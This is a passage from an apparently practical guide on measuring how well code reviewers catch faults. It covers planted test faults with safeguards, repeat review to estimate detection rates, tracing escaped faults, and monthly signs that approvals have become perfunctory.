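Reviewers should agree in advance to having faults planted in the changes they review, but they should not know when it will happen. Authors have to agree before a planted change carries their name. Outsiders should never plant faults in a project without its maintainers' permission. In 2021 a Linux kernel maintainer banned the University of Minnesota from contributing after researchers there had secretly submitted faulty patches to test the project's review.

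A planted fault that reaches users is worse than no test at all, so a few precautions are essential:

- The merge system refuses every planted change, however many people approve it.
- At least two people hold the list of planted faults, in case one is away.
- The reviewer learns about the fault as soon as they finish, and someone closes the change.
- No planted fault can do damage when automated tests run it, which rules out code that deletes data or sends out passwords.
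- Someone searches the shared code every month for each fault on the list.

Reviewers will learn any pattern in the planted faults. If the faults always arrive on a Monday or involve an off-by-one error, people will look for those signs and catch fewer real faults. Whoever plants them should vary the timing, the author and the kind of fault, and ask reviewers afterwards whether they had guessed. The airport study suggests placing more false threats in cluttered bags, where they look more natural, while keeping some in simple images so that screeners don't stop checking those. In code, that means planting some faults in short, dull changes. If an AI reviewer comments first, the team should count only the planted faults that the AI missed, because those are the ones the person has to find.

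### Reviewing the same change twice

A team can also estimate d without planting faults, by giving some changes to a second reviewer who doesn't know they have already been reviewed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 faults, the second finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The first reviewer caught 18 of the second's 24, so their detection rate is about 75%. The second caught 18 of the first's 30, or 60%. If the first reviewer's 30 faults are 75% of the total, there are 40 in all. The two reviewers found 36 different faults between them, so they both missed about four.

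This assumes that the two people miss faults independently. But both will tend to find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones, so the method overestimates d and underestimates how many faults escaped. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a related method to estimate how many relevant documents reviewers have yet to find, and it worked well in simulations. There seems to be no published trial of repeat review on pull requests.

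### Tracing faults back to their review

When a fault reaches users, a team can look up the change that introduced it and see who reviewed it, how quickly and with what comments. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) does this for Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, using a design from medicine to compare reviews that missed a security defect with reviews that caught one. A team that looks only at its failures might blame large changes without noticing that it catches just as many faults in them.

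Tracing is better for finding causes than for measuring d. If reviewers caught 60 faults and 20 more turned up later, they seem to have caught 75%. But if another 20 are still undiscovered, the real figure is 60%.

### Signs that approval has become a formality

A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so one sign is rarely enough to show that a change went unread. In a study of five large projects described by Voss (2026), reviewers approved 64.7% of pull requests without comment. Authors were more likely to add code after these approvals, and the reviewer may never have looked at that code. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns that agents' changes are easy to approve because they look clean and pass their tests. It cites research that found more duplicated code in agents' changes than in human-written ones.

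These are worth counting every month:

| Sign | What to count |
|---|---|
| Approval faster than reading | Changes of over 100 lines approved at more than 1,000 lines an hour |
| Silence | Silent approvals as a share of all human approvals |
| No objections | Reviewers who approved 50 changes in a row without asking for a revision |
| Bursts | Five or more approvals by one person within ten minutes |
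| Late additions | Merged changes that gained code after the last approval |
| Fixed partners | Pairs of people who approve nearly all of each other's changes |
| Missed tests | Planted faults that reviewers missed over the past three months |

The thresholds are only starting points, and a team should mainly compare each count with its own counts from the previous six months. This comparison would have shown the decline at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the share of changes with a substantive review fell by almost half.

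Each month, someone can also pick 20 approvals at random and ask the reviewers, within a day or two, what the change does and what could go wrong with it. Anyone who read the change should be able to answer in a minute. If six of the 20 can't, the share of all approvals that reviewers can't explain is probably between 12% and 54%, which is enough to act on. A second person can then review the same 20 changes without seeing the first reviews. These second reviews take about nine hours and gradually build the data for estimating d.

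If the signs get worse, the team should first check whether reviewers have enough time. If they don't, the team should reduce the number of changes or find more review hours. Asking for more comments will mostly add comments rather than improve the review.

Reading an extra 50 of the unread changes each month takes about 23 hours. If readers catch 60% of faults, one month with no faults found shows only that fewer than about 10% of the unread changes are faulty. After a year with none found, that limit falls to about 0.8%, if the share of faulty changes has stayed roughly the same. A new model or a new auto-approval rule could change that share, and the count would then have to start again.
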